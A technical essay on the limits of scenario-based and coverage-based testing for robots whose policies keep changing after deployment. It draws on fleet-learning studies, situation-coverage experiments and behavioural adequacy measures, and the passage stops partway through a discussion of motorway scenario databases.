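# Why scenario-based testing struggles to cover the behaviour of robots that keep learning after deployment

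## Robots that learn in use, and how scenario tests work

In scenario-based testing, engineers describe a course of events that a robot might meet at work, such as a box appearing in its path, run the robot through it in simulation or on real hardware, and judge the result. Developers then treat a collection of these tests as evidence of how the robot will behave in events that nobody tested. This inference holds only if the tested events resemble the untested ones and the robot follows the same rules at work as it did in the test.

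A robot that keeps learning after deployment stops following the rules it followed in testing. A robot tested thoroughly in March may grip, steer or wait differently by April because it has learned from a month of work. In 2026, research groups ran fleets of up to 96 such robots and updated their control software while the robots worked.

### A delivery robot in a hospital

A hospital might use a delivery robot that has wheels, an arm with a gripper, and two cameras, one on its mast and one at its wrist. Sensors in its joints measure the arm's position. Staff give the robot instructions in words, such as "bring the blood samples from ward 4 to the laboratory". To do this, it has to pick up the right box, find its way along a corridor full of beds and visitors, share a lift, and put the box down where a technician expects it.

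This robot is hypothetical, but most of its parts exist. Aethon's Tug already carries material through hospitals, though it cannot handle objects, and the Operating Room Bot in *ORB* (2025) has a suction grip for operating-room supplies. The arm matters because driving is only part of a delivery. In the simulation model of *When Hospital Robots Ask Staff for Help* (2026), staff have to walk to the robot to load it and come to the destination to receive the item. The model also gives each mission a 2% chance of a fault, which takes 12 minutes on average to clear. A robot can therefore complete its missions and still save the staff no work, as *A State Based Dispatch Controller for Hospital Delivery Robots* (2026) points out.

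During the day, the robot records its camera images and movements, and whether staff marked each delivery as a success. At night, a computer uses these records to adjust the robot's control software, and the robot starts work with the new version at six in the morning. The hardware, the building and the wording of the instructions stay the same.

### Policies and how they change

The part that changes at night is the policy, the learned rule that maps what a robot senses, and any instruction, to its next actions. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, Yu, Yu, Lin and colleagues (2026) use a vision-language-action model as the policy. This is a large neural network that takes camera images and a worded instruction and outputs robot actions. They write the policy as π_θ(A_t | o_t, g), where o_t is the observation at time t (camera images and joint readings), g is the instruction, and A_t is the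 next short run of actions (30 actions in their robots, or about one second of movement). θ stands for the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The bar means "given". The policy assigns probabilities to possible actions and draws from them, so the same image can produce different movements.

A behaviour is a kind of action sequence that a robot selects in a given context. Waiting behind a bed that blocks the corridor is one behaviour, and squeezing past it is another. Learning after deployment means any change in a robot's behaviour that results from experience in use and that the robot keeps for later tasks. Each such change is an update.

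An update can change different parts of a robot. The simplest kind changes the policy's own weights, as in the hospital robot's nightly training. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Han, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, also describes systems that keep the large network fixed and train a small component beside it. One of them, Q-Planning, learns to score the actions that the original policy proposes, and the robot then acts on those scores. The manufacturer of such a robot could truthfully say that its main model never changes, even though the robot would still act differently from month to month.

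A robot can also learn by storing knowledge while its weights stay the same. LYRA, another system in the survey, converts human corrections into code that the robot can reuse in later tasks. If a porter showed the hospital robot how to free a jammed fridge door, the robot would store the manoeuvre as a skill and use it the next time a door sticks.

The least visible kind of change comes from the robot's recent history. *VLRLA* (Shi, Tang and colleagues, 2026) adds a memory module to a vision-language-action model. The module uses earlier observations, actions and rewards to alter the internal signals from which the frozen network generates movements. No weights change while the robot works. In one experiment, a robot was told to "put the power adapter into the plate" when there was a green plate and a yellow one. Only one colour earned a reward, and the robot was not told which. Success rose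 after the first attempt, once the memory held a reward signal, and kept rising over later attempts (averaged over 44 runs). The robot chose its plate according to what had happened before, although the weights and instruction were the same and the view of the table was much the same.

In simulation, the robot's behaviour depended strongly on its recorded history. When Shi and colleagues blanked the history in a simpler version of the system, success stayed near zero, although this may be partly because a blank history was unlike most of the network's training data. When they loaded the history of one run into another run of the same task, the initial success rate rose from about 0.55 to 0.7 on a bottle task and from about 0.65 to 0.85 on a cup task. The size of the benefit on real robots is less certain. In 15 runs per fruit, the robot placed a starfruit successfully 4 times on the first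 attempt and 10 times on the fourth, but it showed no steady improvement with a grape.

A robot's behaviour can change even when its weights are frozen. To repeat a result, a tester also needs the robot's learning history, meaning the ordered experience that produced its current policy, or at least a copy of whatever the robot stored from that experience.

### What survives a reset

Some of these changes disappear when the robot starts its next task, while others persist. Han and colleagues tell them apart by what remains after a declared reset, when the system clears its temporary state. They distinguish four levels of evidence.

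| Level | What the evidence has to establish | Example in the hospital robot |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Feedback changes the current attempt, and the change disappears at the reset | After a slip the gripper closes harder on the same box; the next delivery starts from the old setting |
| L1 | Experience leaves a capability that benefits later, independent attempts | Tuesday's policy grips wet boxes better because of Monday's slips |
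| L2 | The system revises part of its own learning procedure, keeps the revision and uses it in later updates | The training program starts to select slips for extra practice, and does so every night from then on |
| L3 | The revised procedure produces larger gains than the old one, from the same starting point, with matched resources and independent tests | Two copies of the robot learn for a month, one with each procedure, and the copy with the revised procedure improves more |

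The survey expresses the difference between L1 and L2 in two equations. Let x be everything the robot has learned, φ the procedure by which it learns, and D the experience of one round:

x(t+1) = U(φ(t), x(t), D(t))

φ(t+1) = R(φ(t), x(t), D(t))

In the first line, the learning procedure turns experience into a new policy, memory or skill, and in the second, the system revises the procedure itself. For a robot at L1, the procedure stays as its designers wrote it, so φ(t+1) = φ(t) and only x changes. At L2, both change. The levels grade the evidence for a claim about a particular system, and a robot with a high level is not necessarily more autonomous or capable than one with a low level.

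Whether adaptation counts as learning after deployment depends largely on when the robot's memory is reset. VLRLA keeps its memory across several attempts at one task. If an operator clears it afterwards, the adaptation belongs at L0 and doesn't count. If the operator loads it into the next run, as Shi and colleagues did with the bottle and the cup, the adaptation begins to look like L1.

A tester can watch an L0 change from start to finish within a single test. After an L1 change, the robot no longer runs the policy that was tested. After an L2 change, the tester also can't assume that the learning procedure is the same when working out what the robot might become. The term behaviour space, meaning all the behaviours a robot can select, therefore needs a qualifier for a learning robot, because the behaviour space of its present policy can be far smaller than the space of everything it could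 do after any update it is allowed to make.

### Two fleets that learn while they work

In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran 16 two-armed robots on eight tasks. Four involved restocking shelves, as in a grocery store, and four were longer, such as brewing tea or packing shoes. All 16 robots shared one policy. Its training began with 652.5 hours of earlier recordings, which included human demonstrations, successes and failures of older policies, and sessions in which an operator explored ways to fail.

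The robots then worked for four hours and produced about 60 robot-hours of new experience. Each finished attempt went to a central computer, marked as a success or failure. An operator could take over when an attempt went wrong, and the takeover became training data too. Every 50 training steps, the computer sent the current policy to the whole fleet. The median time from sending to loading was 38 seconds, and robots switched versions only between attempts. Because the robots shared a policy, one robot's failure at making tea could change how another restocked a freezer.

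A policy that had learned from demonstrations alone scored 0.76 on average. Training on the stored recordings raised the average to 0.88, and the robots' four hours of work in service then raised it to 0.95. The work in service had the largest effect on the long tasks, where the score rose from 0.79 to 0.91. Long-task scores are averaged over the steps of a task, with half a point for a step that needed a second try, so a score of 0.91 does not mean that the robots completed 91% of the long tasks correctly.

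Yu and colleagues scaled the idea up to 96 robots under the name Collective Experience Learning. After a first phase with human teachers, people no longer supplied actions to copy. Operators marked each attempt as a success or a failure, reset the table and watched for danger. The learning algorithm imitates only successful attempts. When an attempt fails, the algorithm takes roughly the last three seconds before the failure, finds similar moments in successful attempts by any robot in the fleet, and trains more heavily on those. The computers sent out new weights every 500 training steps in sessions of seven to eight hours, and different robots could run different versions of the policy at the same time. In one day the 96 robots made 9,834 attempts at packing a phone and its accessories into a box. The policy's success rate rose from 79.2% to 98.3%.

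Smaller fleets sometimes got worse at their tasks as they learned. On a phone-charging task, learning from two robots lowered the success rate from 60.0% to 40.0%, a drop too large to attribute to chance in 120 trials. With eight robots, the policies for phone packing and stool assembly also finished below their starting points, though chance could explain those declines. Yu and colleagues suspect that a few robots collect too narrow a range of successes to correct the failures they encounter. The update schedule also affected performance. In a comparison with 16 robots, sending out new weights every 500 steps led to 86.7% success at phone packing, compared with 75.0% when they were sent every 100 steps.

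Neither group describes a test that a new policy had to pass before the robots loaded it. The algorithm that Wang and colleagues published sends out a new policy based only on its step counter. Yu and colleagues tested their policies carefully once the learning had ended, running 120 unassisted trials for each policy and task on two robots that had contributed no experience. While the fleets were learning, safety depended mainly on the people beside the robots. Wang and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that their learning method does not explicitly model safe execution.

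Other designs do check changes before release. Han and colleagues describe RegenHarness, which changes the software around a robot's model, such as the rules for recovering from errors. It keeps a proposed change separate from the released version, runs regression checks (repeats of earlier tests, to catch new faults) and can return to an older version.

Both fleets consisted of robots from the manufacturer AgiBot, whose staff took part in both studies. The studies show what a well-equipped developer can do, but provide little evidence of how common the practice is. The hospital robot, with one update a night, changes slowly compared with these fleets.

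### A scenario test from description to verdict

A test scenario describes a course of interaction between a robot and its surroundings. It usually begins as an abstract description with some details left unspecified. *Scenario-based System Testing for Distributed Robotics Applications* (2026) defines scenarios using parameters, a precondition that must hold before the scenario starts, actions with guards, and a signal that ends the scenario. A guard is a condition that triggers its action whenever it is true. In one of the paper's examples, a rover can begin approaching a target only when it is in its initial state, the test crew has placed it at its starting position, and the command centre has sent the order to drive.

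An engineer might write a scenario for the hospital robot in which the robot is carrying samples along a corridor (the precondition). When it comes within a certain distance of a doorway (the guard), a box appears in front of it (the action). The scenario ends when the robot reaches the laboratory or the time runs out. This description fits thousands of different tests, so to run one, the engineer or a program has to choose a value for every detail it leaves open. *Replicable Simulation-Based Robot Validation through Provenance* (2026) describes software that combines the abstract scenario with a template of variations. The software fixes the layout of the surroundings, the robot's starting position, its goals, the obstacles, the sensor settings and the random seeds, the numbers that determine every "random" event in a simulation. The hospital test might then have a corridor 2.4 metres wide,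 a box 40 centimetres high and a trigger distance of 1.5 metres.

The test can run in a simulator or in a real corridor. *Scenario Execution for Robotics* (2024) contains a simulated version of almost the same test. The software tracked a mobile robot's true position and, when the robot came close to a chosen point, placed a box right in front of it. The box was not on the robot's map, but the robot drove around it and reached its goal. The software also ran a navigation scenario with two physical robots and a similar scenario in simulation.

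*Property-Based Testing in Simulation for Verifying Robot Action Execution in Tabletop Manipulation* (2021) describes the trade-off between testing robots in simulation and in the real world. Real tests are complex to set up, so a developer can seldom run enough of them to test a whole robot system adequately. Simulated tests are cheap, fast, safe for the robot and easy to automate, but less realistic. They also still require some manual work, because engineers often build each scene by hand and then have to alter it for the next test. The paper's framework therefore generates the scenes automatically.

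*RoboVAST* (2026), a framework for running scenario tests in large numbers, evaluates each completed run in two steps. The first function turns the raw output of the run into a trace, an orderly record of what happened. The second, the test oracle, turns the trace into a pass or a fail, or into a number such as the smallest distance between the robot and the box. More generally, a test oracle is whatever decides whether the behaviour seen in a test was acceptable. It may be a program or a person with a list of criteria.

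Yu and colleagues used an unusually explicit list of this kind. In the flower-arranging task, a trial fails if the robot shifts the vase by more than two centimetres. In most of the tasks, it fails if the robot makes no real progress for more than eight seconds or closes its gripper on nothing three times in a row. Poking the table counts as a failure in stool assembly but is not among the criteria for phone packing, so a policy that poked the table and then closed the box neatly would pass. The oracle for the hospital robot might require the robot to deliver the samples within five minutes without touching the box or any person. If nobody thought to add that the samples must stay upright, a robot that swerved hard enough to tip them over would pass.

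The scenarios a developer needs depend on the robot's operating domain, the conditions in which it is declared fit to work. For the hospital robot, these might be four named floors, corridors at least two metres wide, dry floors, normal lighting and loads of up to five kilograms. The engineer draws parameter values from the ranges set by the operating domain, so a corridor 2.4 metres wide belongs in the tests but a staircase does not. Coverage is the extent to which a set of tests has exercised what can happen within those limits.

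Each test result also applies to a particular robot running particular software. *Replicable Simulation-Based Robot Validation through Provenance* describes a system that records this link automatically, so that an outsider can trace each result to the scenario and robot configuration that produced it. Suppose the hospital robot passes 400 scenarios on Monday afternoon, then starts work at six on Tuesday morning with a different policy. The record ties all 400 results to Monday's policy.

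## What it means for tests to cover behaviour

Suppose that nobody updates the hospital robot's policy on Monday night, so that its 400 passes still describe the robot that starts work on Tuesday. They remain results for 400 particular events, and the corridors will produce others. Engineers express coverage as a fraction: they list the items that the tests ought to reach, count those that the tests did reach, and divide. *WM-Cov* (2026), a method for rating sets of simulated driving tests, applies this to one feature of the tests at a time, such as the type of interaction. If T is the test set and Ω is the list of categories for that feature, then:

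Cov(T) = (number of categories in Ω that T reaches) / (number of categories in Ω)

A score of 100% means that the tests reached everything on the list. The list is complete only if it contains everything that matters, which the score doesn't measure. If an engineer lists dry, wet and icy roads, three tests can score 100% without testing snow.

The meaning of a score also depends on the kind of item in the list. Five kinds are relevant to robots.

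| Kind of coverage | What the engineer counts | Example in the hospital robot | What a full score can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Statements, branches or functions of the software | Every line of the lift-calling program runs at least once | The program has no lines for a lift that stops between floors |
| Requirements | Written rules for what the robot must do | Tests check that the robot stops for a person in its path | Nobody wrote a rule about glass doors |
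| Scenarios | Described courses of interaction | A box appears in front of the robot near a doorway | The robot avoids the box and then meets a bed that no scenario includes |
| Situations | Starting states, with rules for how the surroundings may develop | A narrow corridor with one bed and two moving visitors | Visitors on crutches count as ordinary visitors, but the robot misjudges their speed |
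| Behaviours | Kinds of action sequence that the robot selects | Waiting behind a bed, squeezing past it, turning back | The robot squeezes past safely in the test but catches a drip stand elsewhere |

*Coverage based testing for V&V and Safety Assurance of Self-driving Autonomous Vehicles* (Tahir and Alexander, 2020) reviewed 26 papers on coverage-based testing. Twelve measured coverage of requirements, eight of scenarios and six of situations. Nearly half did not name their criterion, so the reviewers had to infer it. Ordinary robot projects may not measure coverage at all. *Beyond the Control Equations* (2026) examined 141 repositories of robot control software and found evidence of testing in 90. Most of these projects relied on simulator runs that developers started by hand and judged by eye, without an explicit coverage criterion.

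### Snow and an ice-cream van

*Situation coverage* (Alexander, Hawkins and Rae, 2015) illustrates the gaps in the first three kinds of coverage with two imaginary courier robots. One robot meets an ice-cream van with a large object on its roof, presumably a plastic cone. The robot mistakes the object for a missile or a tank gun and swerves across the opposite lane and through a garden fence. The other leaves the road to avoid a pile-up, having calculated that it can stop on the grass before it reaches a crowd of children. Snow covers the grass, so the brakes have no effect and the robot slides towards the children.

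Code coverage could miss both faults. If the courier's software distinguishes dry, wet and icy weather, a tester can run every branch by testing in all three, but this won't reveal that the software has no branch for snow. Code coverage is even less informative for a learned policy. A vision-language-action model performs nearly the same calculations on every image, so a single test can run almost all of its code.

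Even in conventional software, a test can run a piece of code without running it in the circumstances where it fails. *SafePlanner* (2026) tested the planning software of Baidu's Apollo driving system. The tests ran 83.63% of the functions and 63.22% of the decisions, and revealed 520 hazardous behaviours, which the researchers grouped into 15 cases. An engineer could not have predicted the number of hazards from either percentage. Many of the decisions that the tests never reached dealt with problems such as start-up failures and system errors.

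Requirements coverage fails in the snow story if nobody wrote a requirement for snow. Tests based on requirements mainly check whether a robot meets its specification. In that case the specification itself is wrong, and the tester may have overlooked snow just as the author did.

Scenario coverage fails for a different reason. Alexander and colleagues expect testers to explore only a few scenarios, each along a narrow course. The courier gets into danger because its reaction to the pile-up takes it off the planned course. This criticism applies most strongly to fixed scripts. The corridor test with the box allows thousands of variations in width, distance and timing, but it still focuses on one planned encounter.

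### How situation coverage works

Situation coverage is the share of possible situations, grouped into classes, that a test set has exercised. *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car* (Hawkins and Alexander, 2019) defines a situation as a starting state plus rules for projecting future states. In the hospital, this could be a corridor with three visitors who walk towards different rooms and step aside when the robot comes close. The robot's movements affect theirs, so the same situation can develop in many ways.

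Alexander and colleagues distinguish large-scale from small-scale measures. At the large scale, the tester checks what the whole setting contains, so a hospital map with a lift and a bed covers both. At the small scale, the tester records the encounters that occur during the run, such as the robot sharing the lift with the bed. The large-scale measure is easy to apply before a test starts, but it counts the lift as covered even if the robot never goes near it. The small-scale measure avoids this mistake but makes tests harder to generate, because the tester has to find starting states that lead to the desired encounter. Alexander and colleagues suggest automated search for this.

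The size of the list depends on how the engineer combines the features. In the main example, a simulated car drives through junctions whose roads can point in four directions. Each junction has one or more of these roads, which gives 2⁴ − 1 = 15 possible shapes. The car also has to deal with four types of road user: cars, bicycles, lorries and pedestrians. The list has 15 + 4 = 19 items if the tests must include each shape and each type at least once, but 15 × 4 = 60 if they must include each type at each shape.

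The 60 boxes are two-way combinations. N-way coverage means that the tests include every combination of values for any N features. A hospital robot with ten features of four values each has 40 single values, 720 pairs, 7,680 triples and about a million (4¹⁰) combinations of all ten features. Covering every pair takes far fewer than 720 tests, because each test includes 45 pairs. *OGAM* (2026) used pairwise coverage to test how vision-language-action models respond to instructions such as "put the object in the container". Covering every combination of action, object and destination would have required 234 instructions, but 90 were enough to cover every pair.

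Some combinations cannot occur, such as a crowd in an empty corridor. *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (2025) removes these from the grid, since no test could cover them.

Pairwise tests can miss faults that depend on three or more features. Alexander and colleagues describe a car that does not allow for the way a long lorry swings out as it turns. The fault might appear only when the lorry and the car approach from particular directions at particular times, so a tester could tick all 60 boxes without ever seeing it.

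### The uniformity hypothesis

Each box represents far more situations than anyone will test. An engineer who ticks it after one test assumes that the robot behaves alike, or at least fails alike, in every situation in the box. This assumption is called the uniformity hypothesis. For failures, it holds for a class C of situations if, for any two situations s and s′ in C, the robot fails in s exactly when it fails in s′.

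For the hospital robot, one class might be "one person in a narrow corridor with normal lighting". It includes a child, a man on crutches and a doctor whose white coat blends into the wall behind her. If the policy detects everyone except the doctor, a test with the child won't reveal the failure. The engineer could split the class by clothing, but would still have to assume that the policy works equally well for everyone in each smaller class.

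Repeating tests within a class helps somewhat. Alexander and colleagues suggest that a tester might want ten different runs in each class. But if the robot fails in 10% of the situations in a class, the probability that ten randomly chosen runs all pass is still 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The hypothesis also concerns only one policy, so an update can make it false for a class where it used to be true.

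Every kind of coverage relies on some version of this assumption. A programmer who runs a branch once assumes that it would also work with other inputs. Alexander and colleagues use this similarity to argue that the problems of knowledge in situation coverage are "not fatal". They point to DO-178C, a standard for aircraft software, which requires a strict form of code coverage known as MC/DC, where tests have to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. They call the rationale for trusting this measure "extremely flimsy", but consider the requirement justifiable because it is one part of a larger safety effort. Situation coverage could also be part of such an effort.

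The comparison is a good reason to allow situation coverage as one form of evidence, but it doesn't establish how much confidence a given score deserves. Alexander and colleagues themselves say this is unclear for scores below 100%.

Alexander and colleagues also argue that several weak pieces of evidence can together support a strong claim. Testing alone cannot support a claim that software fails dangerously less than once in 10,000 hours, but it can contribute to claims that are several orders of magnitude stronger. This works best when the pieces of evidence have different gaps. Alexander and colleagues think they often will, because listing terrains and types of weather is a very different task from writing requirements, and people who do different tasks are less likely to make the same mistake. That is plausible, but people doing different tasks could still overlook the same thing, such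 as snow, if none of them has worked in a cold country.

Their remaining argument is that anyone who calls a test set adequate is claiming that it includes an adequate range of situations, whether or not they have written those situations down. This is a strong argument for writing the list down so that other people can criticise it, though the claim of adequacy may still be unjustified.

Alexander and colleagues set a condition that would answer much of this criticism. A coverage measure needs a theory that explains why the robot would fail in similar ways across the situations in each class. The theory could draw on past trouble with similar robots, an abstract model of how a robot works or a systematic breakdown of its surroundings. They expected developers to build such theories over time. In the 2026 study *In the Driver's Seat*, which examined autonomous-driving testing at several companies,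 practitioners reported no established method for telling when they had covered enough scenarios. The "not fatal" argument therefore supports using situation coverage to check a test set, but does not yet support reading the score as a measure of safety.

### Does situation coverage find more faults than random testing?

Alexander and colleagues also predicted that situation coverage would be a cost-effective way to find faults, and that experiments would confirm it. Researchers test such predictions by putting known faults, called seeded faults, into a robot's software and comparing how often different sets of tests reveal them.

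Hawkins and Alexander tried this with a simulated car that had to find a target on a road network without hitting anything or leaving its lane. They described each map by three distances: from the car's start to the target, from the target to the nearest obstacle, and from the target to the previous junction. Dividing each distance into six levels gave 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 cells. A program generated 20,000 random maps and simulated only those that fell into an empty cell. The comparison method simulated every map it generated and stopped after the same amount of computing time. Both methods ran each simulated map seven times, with a different seeded fault each time, and the researchers repeated the experiment five times.

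The guided method filled about 170 cells on average, and random testing filled about 78. Both found all seven faults. The guided method found an average of 5.05 faults per map, and random testing found 4.50. But random testing used shorter routes, so it completed 218 maps in the time the guided method took to complete about 170. In total, that works out at roughly 980 detections for random testing and 860 for the guided method.

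The guided maps may have revealed more faults simply because the journeys were longer. Their largest advantage, 16 percentage points, was on two faults that appear only when the car overtakes, and a longer journey gives the car more chances to overtake. In another experiment, Hawkins and Alexander varied coverage between 38% and 68%. Coverage explained only about 17% of the variation in how often runs revealed a fault (r² = 0.17).

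Hawkins and Alexander suspected that the faults they had seeded were too easy to find. The car had an accident in about a third of runs even without a seeded fault, which would have masked subtler faults, so they had used only seven of the original 20. They concluded that situation coverage probably offers no significant benefit for such simple software, and conjectured that it would do better with more mature systems.

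In *Intersection focused Situation Coverage-based Verification and Validation Framework for Autonomous Vehicles*, Tahir and Alexander (2021) used a more realistic simulator, in which a car with a camera met another car at a T-junction. They defined 12 types of encounter and eight environmental conditions, such as fog and road friction, each with six levels. Their program favoured the values it had used least. They seeded three faults into the system that detects the other car, and ran 100 tests with each method for each version of the software.

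| Version of the car | Failures in 100 random tests | Failures in 100 coverage-guided tests |
|---|---|---|
| No seeded fault | 30 | 30 |
| Needs near-certainty before it accepts a detection | 69 | 58 |
| Reacts only to cars near the centre of the image | 54 | 51 |
| Reacts only to cars that are extremely close | 40 | 37 |

Random testing produced more failures with every fault, though with 100 runs each, chance could explain the differences. Tahir and Alexander see the benefit of their guided method in more reliable failure rates, which could show a developer which encounters to work on. Random testing tried some encounters so rarely that their failure rates were erratic, with a few reaching 100%, while the guided tests were spread more evenly. This advantage is real but modest at this scale, since 100 runs provide only about eight for each type of encounter. The program also balanced the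 values of each feature separately, which left almost all of the full grid's 12 × 6⁸ (about 20 million) combinations untested.

Proma and Alexander (2023), in *Systematic Situation Coverage versus Random Situation Coverage for Safety Testing*, repeated the experiment with milder versions of the three faults. They expected the guided method to do better once the faults were harder to find, but random testing again revealed more. With one of these faults, the car failed 27 times in the guided tests, fewer than with no seeded fault. That fault's effect was evidently smaller than the ordinary variation between runs.

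*Simulation-Based Testing of RCM-Constrained Robotic Software via Task Manifolds* (2026), a small study of a different kind of robot, supports this. It compared random tests with a method that placed one test in every cell of a grid. The failure rates were similar. Random testing recorded slightly more failures even though it left some cells empty, but this was a single run, so the small difference means little.

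Random tests can produce events that the engineer never thought to list. *Coverage-Driven Verification* (2015) tested the software of a robot that hands objects to people. Tests generated from the engineers' model of the task missed a case that only the random methods exposed, in which the robot started long after the handover had begun, reset itself and waited for a signal.

The mine-drone study by Proma, Hodge and Alexander (2025), in *SCALOFT*, is more favourable. A simulated drone surveyed a mine in 32 situations, which combined five yes-or-no conditions: whether it had to turn a corner, whether an obstacle blocked its path, whether it flew near a wall, whether the mine was lit and whether a person was present. The researchers derived three faults from a standard list of hazard guidewords. One delayed the detection of people by three seconds, another reported a false collision every 20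 seconds, and the third made the drone register waypoints as reached too early. All three led to a safety violation that the system detected. The drone also hit a bar in total darkness, apparently without a seeded fault, so the grid of situations also revealed a weakness in the original system. These results show that the method works in principle, but the study did not compare it with random testing, so they don't show that it works better than the alternatives.

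In the newest experiment in this simulator, *Targeting the Right Situations*, Proma (2026) compared random tests with tests chosen for their risk. Expert rules gave each situation a risk score, with high scores for conditions such as darkness and narrow tunnels, and the program kept only situations that scored above 0.7. Proma created five faulty versions of the flight controller and ran each ten times with each method. The risk-guided tests detected the fault in 48 of 50 runs (96%), and the random tests in 12 (24%).

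This result supports a different idea from situation coverage in its original form, because the method deliberately leaves most of the situation space untested and concentrates on the part where experts expect trouble. Proma reports no runs of the unaltered controller in the same high-risk situations, and the earlier study had already found that the drone could crash in the dark, so it is unclear how many of the 48 detections were due to the seeded faults. Alexander and colleagues had warned in 2015 that testers don't always know which situations are difficult, and gave this as a reason to test a diverse range. An expert who rates darkness as dangerous, and so sends the drone into dark tunnels, would still have had little reason to give ice-cream vans a high score.

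### Why code coverage says little about behaviour

In these experiments, the situations covered were only loosely related to the faults found. How much of a program's code a test set covers can be just as loosely related to how much of its behaviour the tests exercise. Fraser and Walkinshaw (2012) point out in *Behaviourally Adequate Software Testing* that a test set covering 75% of a program's branches may exercise 75% of its observable behaviour, but it could just as well exercise 15% or 5%.

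They give the example of a short program that sorts people into weight categories by body mass index (BMI), which is weight divided by the square of height. The program should call anyone with a BMI from 18.5 up to 25 "normal", but a mistake in the code puts the upper limit at 21. Five tests, with BMIs of 17.5, 20.8, 26.2, 31.1 and 43.0, run every branch, and the program gives the correct answer each time. But it would wrongly call a person who is 1.80 metres tall and weighs 75 kilograms overweight, because their BMI is 23.1.

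Fraser and Walkinshaw propose a different standard, based on an idea that Elaine Weyuker published in 1983. If a test set explores a program's behaviour well, someone who sees only the tests' inputs and outputs should be able to work out what the program does. The five BMI tests are far from enough for this.

Their method turns the idea into a measurement. A generator first produces a test set A, and a learning algorithm uses the results to build a model of the program, h. The generator then produces a second test set, B, and the evaluator compares the model's predictions with what the program, c, actually does. The error is the probability that they disagree on an input x drawn from the generator's distribution D:

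error(h) = Pr[h(x) ≠ c(x)], with x drawn from D

Test set A is approximately adequate if the error is below a chosen limit ε. The generator's test sets are "probably approximately adequate" if at least a share 1 − δ of repeated attempts produce an approximately adequate set. The approach adapts probably approximately correct learning, a framework from machine learning.

Fraser and Walkinshaw tested it on 12 small Java programs. They used a search program to optimise some test sets for branch coverage alone and others for both branch coverage and adequacy, repeating each search 30 times. Adequacy measures how well the model's predictions agree with the program, on a scale up to 1. For the BMI program, both kinds of test set covered 89% of the branches on average, but the adequacy score was 0.05 for the sets optimised for branch coverage alone and 0.92 for those optimised for both.

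The more adequate test sets also detected more seeded faults in 11 of the 12 programs. They were much larger, averaging about 35 tests instead of seven, which could have explained the improvement. However, they still did better than random test sets of the same size in nine programs, and the difference was statistically significant in eight of these. The exception in the first comparison was TCAS, an aircraft collision avoidance program, where the more adequate test sets covered fewer branches (79% instead of 87%) and detected fewer faults. A model can predict the tested part of a program well but contain no information about a part that never ran, so Fraser and Walkinshaw treat code coverage as a minimum condition for adequacy.

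The method has other limits that matter for robots. Test sets A and B come from the same source, so both can miss the same rare behaviour and make the score too high. The statistical argument also requires the distribution D to stay fixed. A low score can be hard to interpret too, because the learning algorithm may be unsuited to the program. One program, which calculates a statistical distribution, scored only 0.03 even after the search. The BMI program takes two numbers and returns one of five words, but a model of the hospital robot would have to predict movements from camera images and instructions. An evaluator who got a poor score might not know whether the tests or the model were inadequate. Even a perfect score would mean only that the tests had exercised the behaviour, and somebody would still have to decide whether that behaviour was acceptable.

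### Counting behaviours directly

Most robot testers who measure behaviour coverage count the kinds of action that appeared in the tests, rather than building a model of the robot. This is straightforward when the manufacturer supplies a list of actions. *Lost Between Mind, Model Collaboration, and Motion* (2026), a study of commercial robots that respond to worded prompts, divides the number of actions that the tests triggered by the number in the robot's declared catalogue. A robot that performs 15 of 20 catalogued actions scores 75%. But the score doesn't distinguish between gripping a box and gripping a visitor's sleeve, because both count as "close gripper".

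Learned policies often come without any catalogue. *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) instead describes each test run with a few measurements, divides their ranges into a grid and counts the cells that the runs fill. For the hospital robot, the measurements could be its top speed and its smallest distance from a person. The tester has to choose the measurements for each domain, and a different choice produces a different count from the same runs. The study therefore also compares the final states of the simulations, which do not depend on that choice.

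Coverage also depends on whose behaviour the tester counts. *Assessing Behaviour Coverage in a Multi-Agent System Simulation for Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (Franco-Vivo, 2025) measured the behaviour of simulated pedestrians around a self-driving car. Pedestrians on the pavements of a straight 99-metre road each followed one of six programs. The simplest program chose actions at random. Others made pedestrians step out when the car came close, learn by trial and error when to cross (Q-learning), or plan their path ahead. Franco-Vivo ran five sets of 100 tests for each program, with one to five pedestrians. A test counted as interesting if a pedestrian entered the car's path while the car could still avoid a collision.

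The random pedestrians had by far the highest coverage of actions, and in tests with few pedestrians they also had high coverage of situations, but they were the least useful for testing the car. With one pedestrian, 3.8% of the random tests were interesting, compared with 16.0% for Q-learning. With five, the figures were 22.8% and 40.2%. Part of the gap in situation coverage arose because the simulator stopped each test as soon as it became interesting, which gave the more effective pedestrians less time to reach new situations. The random pedestrians also moved erratically, in ways real people seldom do, and each odd movement added to their coverage.

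Franco-Vivo did not record whether the car passed or failed, since the study was about the pedestrians. Its scores therefore measure how varied the car's surroundings were, not how many of the car's own behaviours the tests brought out. The same distinction applies in the hospital, where a hundred kinds of visitor might all make the robot stop and wait.

To calculate a coverage score for the robot itself, an engineer would need to know how many behaviours its current policy can select. No one knows that number for a large neural network, so the engineer has to estimate it from the behaviours seen so far.

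## Estimating what the tests have missed

Suppose the hospital robot keeps the same policy for 1,000 deliveries. An engineer sorts its behaviour into 80 classes, such as waiting behind a bed or backing out of a full lift. To judge what these runs have missed, the engineer has to answer three separate questions. Is the list of classes complete? How likely is the next delivery to show a class not on the list? How often does the robot fail?

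The answers can differ widely. A robot might have hundreds of behaviours that nobody has seen, each so rare that the next delivery will almost certainly show a familiar one. Another robot might fail in one in ten deliveries, always in ways the engineer already knows, so the hospital couldn't use the robot even though its list of behaviours was complete.

### A full score on an incomplete list

*Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment* (De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp, 2024), a study of recorded motorway traffic, distinguishes coverage from completeness. It defines coverage as how well the collected scenarios capture the relevant aspects of the operating domain or of the recordings, and completeness as the extent to which the recordings and the scenarios taken from them are free of gaps. If a recording lacks the paths of some vehicles, the collection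 can still score highly for coverage, because nothing in it refers to the missing vehicles.

Their experiment shows how easily a coverage score can rise without any gain in information. They used highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways, and treated each of more than 100,000 cars and lorries in turn as the vehicle under test. They looked for ten categories of scenario, such as another car cutting in, and found that at least one applied about 75% of the time. Adding an eleventh category, for having no vehicle in front, would raise the score to 100%. Two very broad categories, "driving on motorway" and driving on any other road, would also give 100%.

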